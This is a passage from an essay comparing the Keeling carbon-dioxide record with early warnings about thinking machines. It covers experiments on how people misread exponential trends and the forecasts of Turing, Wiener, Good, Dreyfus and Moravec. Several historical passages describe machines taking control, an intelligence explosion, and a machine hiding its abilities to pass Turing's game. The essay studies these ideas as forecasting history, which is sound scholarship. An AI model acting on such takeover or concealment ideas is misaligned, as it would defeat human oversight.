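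But this trend had a cause that people could measure separately. "Explained trends do exist", Popper wrote, but they last only as long as the conditions behind them. Here the main condition was the burning of fuel. According to the Scripps account, one can reproduce the Mauna Loa curve by assuming that 57% of fossil-fuel emissions stay in the air. Scripps chose that percentage to match the two ends of the record, so the match at the ends proves nothing. But the same percentage also reproduces the slower rise early on and the faster rise later, which matching the ends did not guarantee.

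Someone who extended the 1959–63 line would have expected carbon dioxide to rise by 13.9 ppm between the start of 1959 and the start of 1978. Applying Keeling's early finding that about half the emitted gas stays in the air to the fuel actually burned gives a rise of 17.1 ppm. The concentration rose by 18.8 ppm. The second estimate has the advantage of using fuel figures that nobody had in 1963, which makes it a conditional prediction.

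This reply has limits, because a constant airborne fraction is not a law of nature either. Bacastow and Keeling point out that in their kind of model the fraction stays constant only while emissions grow exponentially and the oceans and plants respond in proportion. Keeling and colleagues had already noted in 1976 that the rise was not strictly proportional to the fuel burned. The underlying laws concern seawater chemistry and plant growth, and scientists understand plant growth less well. Keeling and Graven report that models still differ on why the land is absorbing so much carbon. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, describes the general problem that someone who knows some of the conditions behind a trend can never be sure of having considered them all.

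Future emissions are even harder to predict because they depend on governments, prices and inventions, the kind of human history Popper had in mind. The defensible statement is therefore that if people burn a given amount of fuel, the concentration will rise by roughly a given amount. This condition hardly weakens a warning, since the person giving it usually hopes to change how much fuel people burn.

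Popper may also have asked too much. He rejected induction, which means inferring what will happen from what has been observed so far. *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* points out that the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rely on inductive inferences throughout their defence of climate science. It would be strange to give only a 50% chance that next May's average carbon dioxide level will exceed this May's. But knowing the cause of the rise gives a better reason to expect it to continue than the trend line does, and it indicates what would have to change for the rise to stop.

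### Conditions for a credible series

The same reasoning suggests six conditions for a series meant to support a warning. None is specific to carbon dioxide, so they also apply to measurements of machine ability.

- The quantity has a fixed definition. In 1978, when Keeling reviewed his samples from 1955 and 1956, he left out those without a humidity measurement, because he could not express them relative to dry air. Air with 316 ppm when dry contains only about 310 ppm if 2% of it is water vapour. At the rate of the early 1960s, that difference equals more than eight years of rise.
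- The calibration is stable, or somebody measures how it changes. Bacastow and Keeling did not know how their standards had drifted after 1974 and warned of a possible error of a few tenths of a ppm by 1978. A new calibration in December 1980 put the correction for the end of 1978 at about 0.13 ppm.
- Other people can repeat the measurement independently. Over the same 19 years, the concentration rose by 17.3 ppm at the South Pole and 18.8 ppm at Mauna Loa, a difference that fits the slow mixing of air between the hemispheres. This agreement is good evidence that the rise was global. It is poor evidence about calibration, because Scripps's standards underlay both records.
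- There are enough readings to exclude chance. The number depends on the scatter, and five yearly averages can be plenty or almost worthless.
- The result does not depend on the person giving the warning. If there are 20 quantities to choose from, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to rise when nothing is happening, the chance that at least one seems to rise is 64%. A rise in a quantity chosen in advance could favour the warning by up to 20 to 1. If the person giving the warning looks at all 20 and shows only one that rises, the ratio is at most about 1.6 to 1.
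- Separate evidence connects the quantity to harm. Without it, even a perfect series leaves the cautious reader of 1957 at one in four.

The Mauna Loa record did not meet all of these criteria when the President's advisers used it in 1965. Keeling belonged to the group that wrote the warning, and NOAA did not begin its own measurements on the mountain until 1974. Keeling did make his work easier to check. According to Sundquist and Keeling, his group's detailed 1965 papers included diagrams and an aerial photograph of the field stations and possible sources of contamination. The advisers had much weaker evidence of harm than of the rise in carbon dioxide.

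## How people read a rising line: experiments from 1975 to 2025

A series can meet all six conditions and still fail as a warning if people misread the graph or draw no conclusion from it. A reader may see which way a line is going without accepting an explanation of why, or accept the explanation without judging the result dangerous, as William Happer's position shows. Psychologists have tested how people read trend graphs since the 1970s. Most of their experiments concern the direction or size of a trend, and a few come close to judgements of danger, but none of the results below shows that a graph changed anyone's mind about the cause.

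### Extending a curve

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a series of yearly values that began in 1970 and multiplied by about 2.7 each year, and asked them to estimate the value for 1979, the tenth year. The series followed e^x, so the right answer was e^10, or about 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that. The direction of the series was obvious, so the task tested their sense of how fast it was growing.

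Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, model the error. A series y = e^(bx) grows by a factor of e^b at each step, but in their model people extend it as if the factor were αe^(βb), where α is about 1 and β is usually below 0.2. In the 1975 example b is 1, so with β at 0.2 people would multiply by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Starting from the 1974 value of 148, they would reach about 400 in 1979.

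One study found that showing people more points did not improve their forecasts. Keeling's frequent readings gave scientists a better estimate of the slope, but a denser graph may do little to help a viewer guess where the line will go.

For carbon dioxide this error is fairly small, because the gas accumulates slowly. Extending the straight line of 1959–63 to 1978 still gives about three-quarters of the actual rise. The error becomes serious when a quantity doubles several times during the forecast period, as in an epidemic or in the research organisation METR's chart of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

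*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* found the same mistake in people's estimates of the recent past. Participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Correcting the mistake increased people's support for social distancing. This is the best evidence here that reading a curve correctly can change what people want done, but the epidemic threatened them within weeks, while the harm from carbon dioxide was decades away.

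How growth is presented also matters. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) turned rising series into falling ones, much as one might show land per person instead of people per square kilometre. People made considerably smaller errors with the falling series, whether they saw numbers or graphs. About a quarter of those who saw the falling numbers gave the mathematically correct continuation.

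*Intuition and exponential growth* compared two descriptions of the same epidemic. One group of about 115 people read the daily percentage growth in cases, and another of about 110 read how many days cases took to double. The table gives the share of each group whose answers were biased.

| Question | Told the daily growth rate | Told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth (9% a day, or doubling in 8 days) | 65% | 41% |
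| Fast growth (26% a day, or doubling in 3 days) | 90% | 67% |
| Effect of slowing the growth from fast to slow | 94% | 87% |

For the fast epidemic, the correct answer was close to a million cases. The median guess was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. Doubling times greatly improved people's forecasts, but they helped much less with judging how much difference slowing the growth would make, which is the most important question for policy.

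Another remedy is a logarithmic scale, which gives equal height to equal ratios. Steady doubling then appears as a straight line, which people extend much more accurately. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), conducted during the coronavirus epidemic, 122 participants each made forecasts from 20 graphs. Their underestimates were largest on ordinary scales and on graphs showing a later stage of the epidemic. On logarithmic scales, some of the forecasts came close to the true value.

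*The exponential growth bias in graphs*, which compared participants from the humanities and the formal sciences, found that both linear and logarithmic scales can mislead when they don't suit the context. On a logarithmic chart, the step from 10,000 to 20,000 patients looks the same size as the step from 10 to 20, which could be disastrous for someone ordering hospital beds. Changing the scale would hardly alter the shape of the Keeling curve, because the carbon dioxide concentration has risen by only about a third since 1958.

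### Expecting the air to follow emissions

People can also extend a rising line correctly but misunderstand what would stop the rise. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on how emissions affect the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. Emissions were then about twice as large as the amount that oceans, plants and soils removed. The concentration keeps rising as long as emissions exceed removal, just as a bathtub keeps filling while more water runs in than drains out. Most of the students believed that the concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal.

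They seem to have assumed that the two graphs should have the same shape, so that the concentration stops rising when emissions stop rising. Keeling and Graven's accounts for 2010–2019 contradict this. People emitted 11.0 billion tonnes of carbon a year, of which 5.1 billion stayed in the air and the oceans and land took up 5.9 billion. Since 2.12 billion tonnes of carbon in the air equals 1 ppm, the concentration would at first have kept rising by 2.4 ppm a year if emissions had stayed at 11.0 billion tonnes. After an immediate cut of 20%, it would still have risen by about 1.4 ppm a year. Halting the rise would have taken a cut of about 46%, followed by further cuts, because the oceans and land absorb less once the concentration stops rising.

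The students' mistake makes delay look safer than it is. Sterman and Booth Sweeney cite surveys in which most Americans called climate change a serious risk but thought large cuts in emissions could wait for more evidence of harm. They suggest that low support for action may owe more to misunderstanding than to impatience or doubts about the risk. That is plausible, but their experiment tested only whether students understood accumulation, not whether those who did wanted action sooner.

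People also misjudge how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. *Public Perceptions of How Long Air Pollution and Carbon Dioxide Remain in the Atmosphere* (Dryden, Granger Morgan and Bostrom, 2018) reports surveys of 119 people by mail in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and 1,013 online across the country. Both groups thought that ordinary air pollution and carbon dioxide each stay in the air for decades. Ordinary pollution typically clears within hours or days, while carbon dioxide stays for hundreds of years. (Revelle and Suess's figure of about 10 years was for a single molecule. When one molecule dissolves in the sea, another usually comes out, so the added amount shrinks far more slowly.) Anyone who thinks of carbon dioxide as smog will expect the curve to fall soon after people cut emissions.

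### Politics and the direction of a line

Some public figures have claimed that global warming stopped in 1998. Lewandowsky (2011), in *Popular Consensus*, tested whether people who doubted human-caused warming would see a pause in the data. He asked 200 participants to extend a graph of global temperatures, labelled as either temperatures or share prices. If opinions about the climate had distorted people's reading, doubters should have seen less of a rise under the temperature label. Participants judged the trend to be rising whatever their attitudes and whichever label they saw. This is evidence only about the direction people saw, since someone who sees a rise can still attribute it to the Sun.

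Political differences did appear when researchers asked how large the change was. In the first of three experiments in *Motivated Attention in Climate Change Perception and Action*, liberals looked more at the rising part of a temperature curve than at its flat part, and they estimated a larger change than conservatives did. Liberals who concentrated more on the rising part gave higher estimates, but not when the same kind of curve had a neutral subject. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary. The findings are compatible with Lewandowsky's result, because people can agree that a line is rising and disagree about by how much.

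A much larger experiment also found a partisan gap in whether people read the direction of a trend correctly. For *Social learning and partisan bias in the interpretation of climate trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) recruited 2,400 people, half liberal and half conservative, through an online marketplace for small jobs. They looked at a NASA graph of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2013 and forecast the amount of ice in 2025. Scientific American's *Harnessing the Power of "Collective Intelligence" to Change Beliefs about Global Warming* describes the graph as a saw-tooth with a downward trend. A forecast counted as correct in direction if it was below the last point on the graph.

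Participants could earn up to $2.50 for accuracy, measured against NASA's projection of 4.04 million square kilometres. Even so, only 60.6% of conservatives and 74.1% of liberals got the direction right on their first attempt. These figures come from the supplementary information and include some additional groups.

The graph may partly explain why this result differs from Lewandowsky's. Guilbeault and colleagues chose it because earlier research had shown that people give too much weight to its last few points, and people can more easily read a jagged line the way they prefer. Sample size may matter too. With 100 people on each side, a gap of 13.5 percentage points would be only about twice its standard error, so a study of 200 people could easily miss it, at least if it scored answers as right or wrong.

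Everyone in the sea-ice experiment then had two chances to revise their answer. In the control groups, where participants saw nobody else's answers, the share who got the trend's direction right rose by only 3.1 percentage points among conservatives and 4.7 among liberals. In the other groups, each participant saw the average answer of four people. In politically mixed groups with no political cues on screen, 88.3% of conservatives ended up with the right direction, compared with 71.3% in all-conservative groups, though there were only five of the latter. Participants exchanged numbers without arguing about the climate, which may partly explain why seeing other people's answers helped.

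Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that political cues, such as party logos on the screen, reduced this learning. The average error in conservatives' forecasts fell by 0.57 million square kilometres in mixed groups without cues, by 0.57 million when participants could see each other's politics and by 0.56 million when they saw party logos, compared with 0.33 million in the control groups. Only the groups without cues differed from the controls by a statistically significant amount, and they only narrowly met that standard. Because the cues made almost no difference to the average improvement, the evidence that they reduced learning comes from how many people got the direction right.

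The researchers used only one graph and could not identify any lasting effect on participants' beliefs about climate change. Their method helped people see that the ice was shrinking, which is a necessary start, but people can forecast Arctic ice correctly without holding any particular view about the cause or danger of its decline.

### Frozen lakes and smooth lines

*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that binary data, which have only two possible values, such as whether a lake froze in a given winter, can make a stronger impression than continuous data. The Keeling curve's admirers, by contrast, credit much of its power to its single continuous line. In experiments with 799 participants, some people saw a town's temperatures and others saw its history of lake freezing, and all of them rated how much climate change had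 affected the town. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trends were equally strong, as *Informing the Boiling Frog* explains.

People who saw the lake record rated the impact 0.40 standard deviations higher than those who saw the temperatures (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the lake record would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperatures about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is real but modest. Oddly, viewers of the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more. The results held up with data from real lakes.

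Computer modelling and further experiments with 398 people suggested that this happens because the yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. A long run of frozen winters followed by a run of mostly ice-free ones looks like two different climates, whereas people get used to a gradual rise. Liu and colleagues recommend such displays to educators and policymakers because both kinds of data are accurate. A critic could answer that an accurate display is still somewhat misleading if it works by giving people a false belief about timing.

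The impression may be partly correct for a real lake. Suppose winter temperatures vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 2°C, and the lake freezes whenever the winter average is below zero. If the long-term average rises from −4°C to +4°C in four equal steps, the chance of freezing falls from 98% to 84%, 50%, 16% and then 2%, more than twice as fast in the middle as at either end. But a lake in a much colder place would freeze every year through the same warming, so its record would show no change.

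This result challenges the idea that a smooth line persuades the public best. The reaction to 400 ppm in 2013 fits the result, since newspapers turned a gradual rise into a yes-or-no event. But the yes-or-no form is much weaker evidence. Keeling's five yearly averages for 1959 to 1963 are in increasing order, which would happen by chance only once in 120 tries. If we record only whether each average was above 318 ppm, the series becomes no, no, no, yes, yes, and chance would put both yeses last once in 10 tries. The reduced record also gives no usable rate of increase, so the President's advisers could not have calculated an airborne fraction from it in 1965.

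Liu and colleagues came closer than most to measuring a judgement of danger, but they asked about the impact on one town, in a question that assumed climate change was the cause. Both displays showed effects of warming, so the study did not test a graph of carbon dioxide. It also does not show how experts or officials, the Keeling curve's most important early audience, would respond. They may judge a graph by its numbers rather than its shape.

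Dutt and Gonzalez gave people with policy backgrounds and a comparison group two problems about how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Most people in both groups answered as if the relationship were a straight line, although the correct answers were nonlinear. A decision aid moved those with policy backgrounds away from linear answers, but it did not help them find the correct ones.

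## Warnings about thinking machines, 1950 to 1973: what they offered as evidence

The people who warned about thinking machines between 1950 and 1973 had no series to show, whereas every participant in those experiments had one to look at. They offered arguments from principle, rough estimates of hardware and a few working programs, and any dates they gave were guesses.

### Turing's numbers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50% by guessing.

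Turing meant this as a forecast, not a warning, and hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. He argued partly from principle that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, so nobody needs to invent a new machine for each new task. The question then became whether one such computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play the imitation game. The argument does not show that engineers could supply the storage, speed and program this would require.

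The rest of Turing's case rested on estimates of storage and programming time. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing preferred the lower values, thought most of the capacity held visual impressions, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹. The computer at Manchester had about 165,000, and he considered 10⁷ practicable with existing techniques. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 billion.) He wanted a faster method, and suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it.

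Turing admitted in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the imitation game.

Anyone could have begun at once to plot the largest computer memory each year against the growth that the storage estimate required. Going from 165,000 to 10⁹ takes between 12 and 13 doublings, so one doubling every four years would have been enough to get there on time. But estimates of the brain's capacity differed by a factor of 100,000, a difference of 66 years at that pace. Turing also thought that the problem was mainly one of programming, and a graph of storage would have tracked only the engineering, which he thought would probably take care of itself.

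### Why the game did not become a yearly test

The 70% figure looks like a better candidate. Turing proposed using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they were right. He asked why this should not be done straight away, and answered that he wanted to know whether imaginable computers could do well, not whether existing ones would. An annual contest loosely based on his game began only in 1991.

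Running Turing's imitation game every year from 1950 would have revealed little for a long time, because interrogators would have spotted every machine. A hundred sessions without a mistake show, with 95% confidence, only that the machine fools fewer than about 3% of interrogators. That could be true of a program five years from success or fifty. Keeling's analyzer could detect a change of half a part per million in carbon dioxide decades before the level was high enough to do serious harm. The imitation game could not detect such early progress, and years of failures would have looked like evidence against Turing's prediction.

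The test would also have been difficult to calibrate, because the interrogators are its measuring instrument. As people learn what computers do badly, they ask about it, so a 70% success rate in 1960 would not be comparable to the same rate in 1970. There was no equivalent of Keeling's manometer to check the interrogators against.

The score is also a doubtful measure of danger. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about 30 seconds before adding 34,957 to 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine has to hide its speed and accuracy at arithmetic to pass. Turing considered it a very strong objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He replied that this need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well anyway. That is a fair answer for his purpose, but not for someone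 worried about danger, since a machine could fail the game and still be much better than people at designing weapons.

### The warnings

Turing gave his warning in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, but he gave no date for this and no measurements.

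Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that machines can go beyond the limitations of their designers and may therefore be both effective and dangerous. His best evidence was a working program for playing checkers (draughts), developed at IBM by the engineer Arthur Samuel. The program chose moves by giving numerical weights to features of the position, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. It adjusted those weights by reviewing past games to see which weights would have fitted the wins best. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs played markedly better than their programmers.

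Most of Wiener's argument would hold even if machines never became cleverer than people. A machine can act faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, so they may learn too late that they should have switched it off. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he realises that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that has learned from war games when to launch missiles may win on points but leave the country destroyed. A graph of machine ability would have added little to this reasoning, except some idea of when people might hand such decisions to machines. Wiener gave no date for the danger. Friends in the field expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make such a prediction because he was not a chess expert.

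In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Norbert Wiener said there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand, which he called "essentially intellectual laziness". He said some people were so dazzled by the word "machine" that they did not see what machines could and could not do. Because this laziness is a human failing, measuring computers would not detect it.

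Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that "A machine is not a genie", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified, and that a machine puts out only what someone has put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.

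Wiener and Samuel disagreed about what the checkers program's victories meant, so more games could not have settled the dispute. William Happer similarly accepts the carbon dioxide readings but denies the danger. Samuel's point also leaves much of Wiener's worry unanswered, because the bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later commented on another of Wiener's papers. He observed that computers were taking over many tasks once thought to be reserved for people, but still called Wiener's concern about automation an "obsession".

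The spread of computers in manufacturing was one trend from these years that did have numbers. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, about one doubling a year. People who feared for factory jobs could cite these figures, but a count of computers in use doesn't measure whether the machines were getting better at thinking.

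The most far-reaching claim came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He wanted it built, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

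Good argued that if a machine became better than people at designing machines, rapid improvement would follow. This is a conditional claim, like the defensible forecasts of carbon dioxide, but nobody had measured how close any machine was to meeting the condition. The argument also implies that a trend recorded before a machine met the condition would be a poor guide to what happened afterwards, because the designers would no longer be human.

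### What a series would have counted

Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by an opinion poll, and researchers in the following years did not agree on a unit for measuring thought. Some described intelligence as a continuum, with the programs of the time at the low end and people further along. In a 1963 anthology on the subject, the editors defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", but nobody could say how far away the goal was or what unit to measure the distance in.

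In 1962 Fred Gruenberger of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, published *Benchmarks in artificial intelligence*, a 13-page list of tasks that most people could do and computers might eventually manage. The tasks were meant as milestones for the field, and the list came nearest to a practical scheme for measuring progress. If someone had left it unchanged and counted each year how many of the tasks computers could do, the counts would have formed a series. The series would have been hard to extrapolate, since one task might take a month and the next thirty years, but both sides could have argued from the same dated facts.

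Researchers tended to write programs for different tasks, or for different versions of one task. A group at Los Alamos produced a chess program in 1956 that played on a six-by-six board. A year later, Bernstein's program played on the full board using an IBM 704. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon then wrote a third. In their expert opinion, based on a handful of games, all three programs played about equally mediocre chess for about the same computing time.

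Logic was an exception, but even there a fair comparison was hard to interpret. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Hao Wang later wrote a program that proved all 52 in less than five minutes, raising the score on the same problems from 73% to 100%. The series ended there because the test could no longer distinguish between programs that scored so high. Wang's program also used no heuristics, the rules of thumb that Simon considered the core of human problem-solving, so by Simon's own theory the score had risen without the machine thinking more like a person.

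Another obstacle was that nobody could collect a small sample of an ultraintelligent machine, as Keeling could with carbon dioxide. The gas he collected in 1955 was the same gas that might do harm a century later in larger amounts. Samuel's checkers program was such a sample only if intelligence comes in amounts and playing checkers well takes a small amount of the same intelligence.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

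In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper published by RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each shown early success on easy tasks, then diminishing returns. Pattern recognition, he found, had been difficult from the start. He compared researchers who extrapolated from the early successes to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the moon.

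The comparison is useful because the climber's height is an excellent data series by most standards. It has a fixed unit, anyone can check it, and it rises with hardly any scatter. At two metres a minute, the trend line would reach the moon in about 365 years. The extrapolation fails because no tree is that tall, and the climber cannot learn that from his own height.

Dreyfus based his view that intelligence was discontinuous in this way partly on how chess players talked through their moves aloud. One player began by saying that he noticed an undefended rook, and only later started searching through possible moves. A program would have to find the rook by checking pieces one after another. The evidence also suggested that a person considers fewer than 100 positions when analysing a move. Dreyfus concluded that a player is first vaguely aware of the whole board, which draws his attention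 to a promising area, and only then counts out the possibilities. On this view, a digital computer that could only count would not gain that awareness by counting more.

*Computers and Thought* (1963) had already stated that nobody had produced any evidence of a barrier. In the same book, Paul Armer of RAND made the more careful claim that even if there was a limit to what machines could do, nothing suggested that they were close to it. Dreyfus thought the recent lack of progress suggested that they were. But he was also extrapolating, from a few programs over about nine years, and the latest of the chess programs he discussed at length had only five or six recorded games. That was too little data to tell a barrier from a slow patch. Within two years a chess program from MIT had beaten Dreyfus himself, and thirty years later a computer beat the world champion, largely by searching through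 possible moves.

People concerned about danger can best reply that Dreyfus left the long-term possibility open. He argued that digital computers could not reach human intelligence, but he allowed that "computers of an entirely different sort" might. He also pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold, using nuclear physics instead of alchemy. If he was right, the early programs were poor evidence about when thinking machines would arrive, but this did not show that the machines never would.

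His objection still stands against any series of test scores, because separate evidence is needed that the scores and the feared ability rise together. Physicists had supplied such evidence for carbon dioxide by measuring how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. For machines, it would have had to come from a theory of what thinking requires, which was itself in dispute.

### Predictions in place of readings

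Researchers had no measurements of machine intelligence, so they described their progress by predicting when they would succeed. Simon said in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

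Dreyfus compared several such predictions with what had happened by the time he wrote.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Position in 1965, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device that reads a whole printed page at a glance | 1957 | 1959 | Not built |
| A computer as world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | No program played even amateur chess |
| An important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | Still a long way off |
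| A reliable and versatile print reader | 1959 | 1964 | None in sight |
| Machine proofs of interesting theorems in number theory | 1960 | 1963 | Not achieved |

Dreyfus was hostile to the field and looked for its failures, but he took most of his evidence from the researchers' own publications. One of his examples shows how easily people could misjudge progress when they had no scale for it. A program had found a short proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, around AD 300.

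The warnings also included rumour. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening. According to Dreyfus, Wiener told a philosophy conference in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves with textbook replies into the middle game. In his *Science* article, Wiener wrote that they played at a respectable amateur standard. In October 1960 the Newell, Shaw and Simon program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. A published table of results would have kept Wiener from making a claim that his critics could easily refute.

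The argument then turned to honesty. Seymour Papert of MIT answered Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" and a section on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Callendar's critics could take their own air samples, so they had not needed to ask whether he was honest.

A missed date damages a forecaster's credibility more than a disappointing reading does. Suppose a listener gives a forecaster a 50% chance of being reliable, and that ten-year predictions come true 70% of the time for reliable forecasters and 20% for unreliable ones. One miss multiplies the odds that the forecaster is reliable by 0.3/0.8, which lowers the chance from 50% to 27%. Three misses lower it to 5%.

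That last figure is too harsh if all three predictions failed for the same reason, such as a belief that progress would be quick, because they then amount to little more than one mistake. But a listener who has only the dates can't tell whether they did. Keeling's first estimate for the South Pole was badly wrong, but it did little damage to his credibility because he kept measuring and soon had a better one. Simon had no comparable way to show that he was right about the direction of progress and wrong only about its pace.

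If Dreyfus described computer chess correctly, a graph of the programs' measured playing strength up to 1965 would have been nearly flat. It would not have helped the optimists in the short run, but it would have lowered expectations before their prediction of a computer chess champion failed, and it would have shown the improvement when it came.

### Michie's survey and the Lighthill report

Expert opinion was another substitute for measurement. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field and published the results in *Nature* the following year. Asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level, most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50. About half considered the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs negligible, but most of the others called it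 substantial.

The survey was more informative than one man's forecast because it showed how much the experts disagreed. But it measured only their opinions, and they had no better way to measure machine intelligence than anyone else. If Michie had repeated the poll every year, he would have had a time series, but a rise in optimism might have reflected a new program, a new grant or a change in who answered.

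In 1973 the Science Research Council, which funded research at British universities, published *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* by the applied mathematician James Lighthill. The survey found that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes that were still very far from being realised. Lighthill attributed much of the trouble to the "combinatorial explosion", the enormous growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its problem gets larger. He also mentioned letters from respected scientists who predicted that machines would exceed human intelligence by 2000, and compared these predictions with the disappointments of the previous 25 years. British support for the subject then fell sharply.

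Lighthill judged whether the research was worth funding, not whether it was dangerous. He compared it with what researchers had hoped for, as Dreyfus had in 1965, because there was no earlier measurement to compare it with. If researchers had promised less, the same work could have looked successful.

The warnings lost credibility along with the promises, although none of their dates had arrived. Turing's and Good's forecasts both ran to the end of the century, and Wiener had named no date. But they shared with Simon the premise that machines would keep improving until they rivalled people, and by 1973 that premise had a poor reputation. Twenty-three of the fifty years in Turing's forecast had passed. Anyone could compare the storage of the newest computers with the 10⁹ binary digits he had predicted, but nobody could say whether the programs were on schedule.

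## Hardware, chess and speech: the series that existed from 1965 to 2010

When Lighthill wrote his survey, engineers had been following one trend in computing for eight years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later of the chip maker Intel, looked at how many transistors and other components it was cheapest to put on one chip. The number had been doubling about every year, and he saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which is ten doublings from about 64. In 1975 he reported that the industry had kept up with his projection, and he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years.

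By 2010, the later warnings about thinking machines had at least three measured trends to draw on: computing power per dollar, the playing strength of chess programs, and the accuracy of speech recognition. Two well-known warnings, in 1993 and 2000, relied on the hardware trend.

### The price of computing

Moore's component counts did not measure the speed or price of a whole computer. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards, beginning with mechanical calculators. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). Speed rose about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years, and the computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. He put the doubling time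 at 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

The price of roughly 1 MIPS shows the trend in round numbers. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives the 1970s figure, and Moravec's 1998 paper gives the others.

| Period | Typical machine | Price of about 1 MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 |
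| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 |

This series was about as good a measurement as the Mauna Loa record. Anyone could check the prices, and the companies that set them were not trying to warn anybody. Its weakest point was the unit, MIPS. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test program and the design of the machine. Moravec replied that the usual tests agreed to within a factor of two. An error of that size shifts a point on the graph by one doubling, or a year or two, which hardly matters over a century.

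What the series lacked was separate evidence connecting computing power to intelligence, let alone to harm.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

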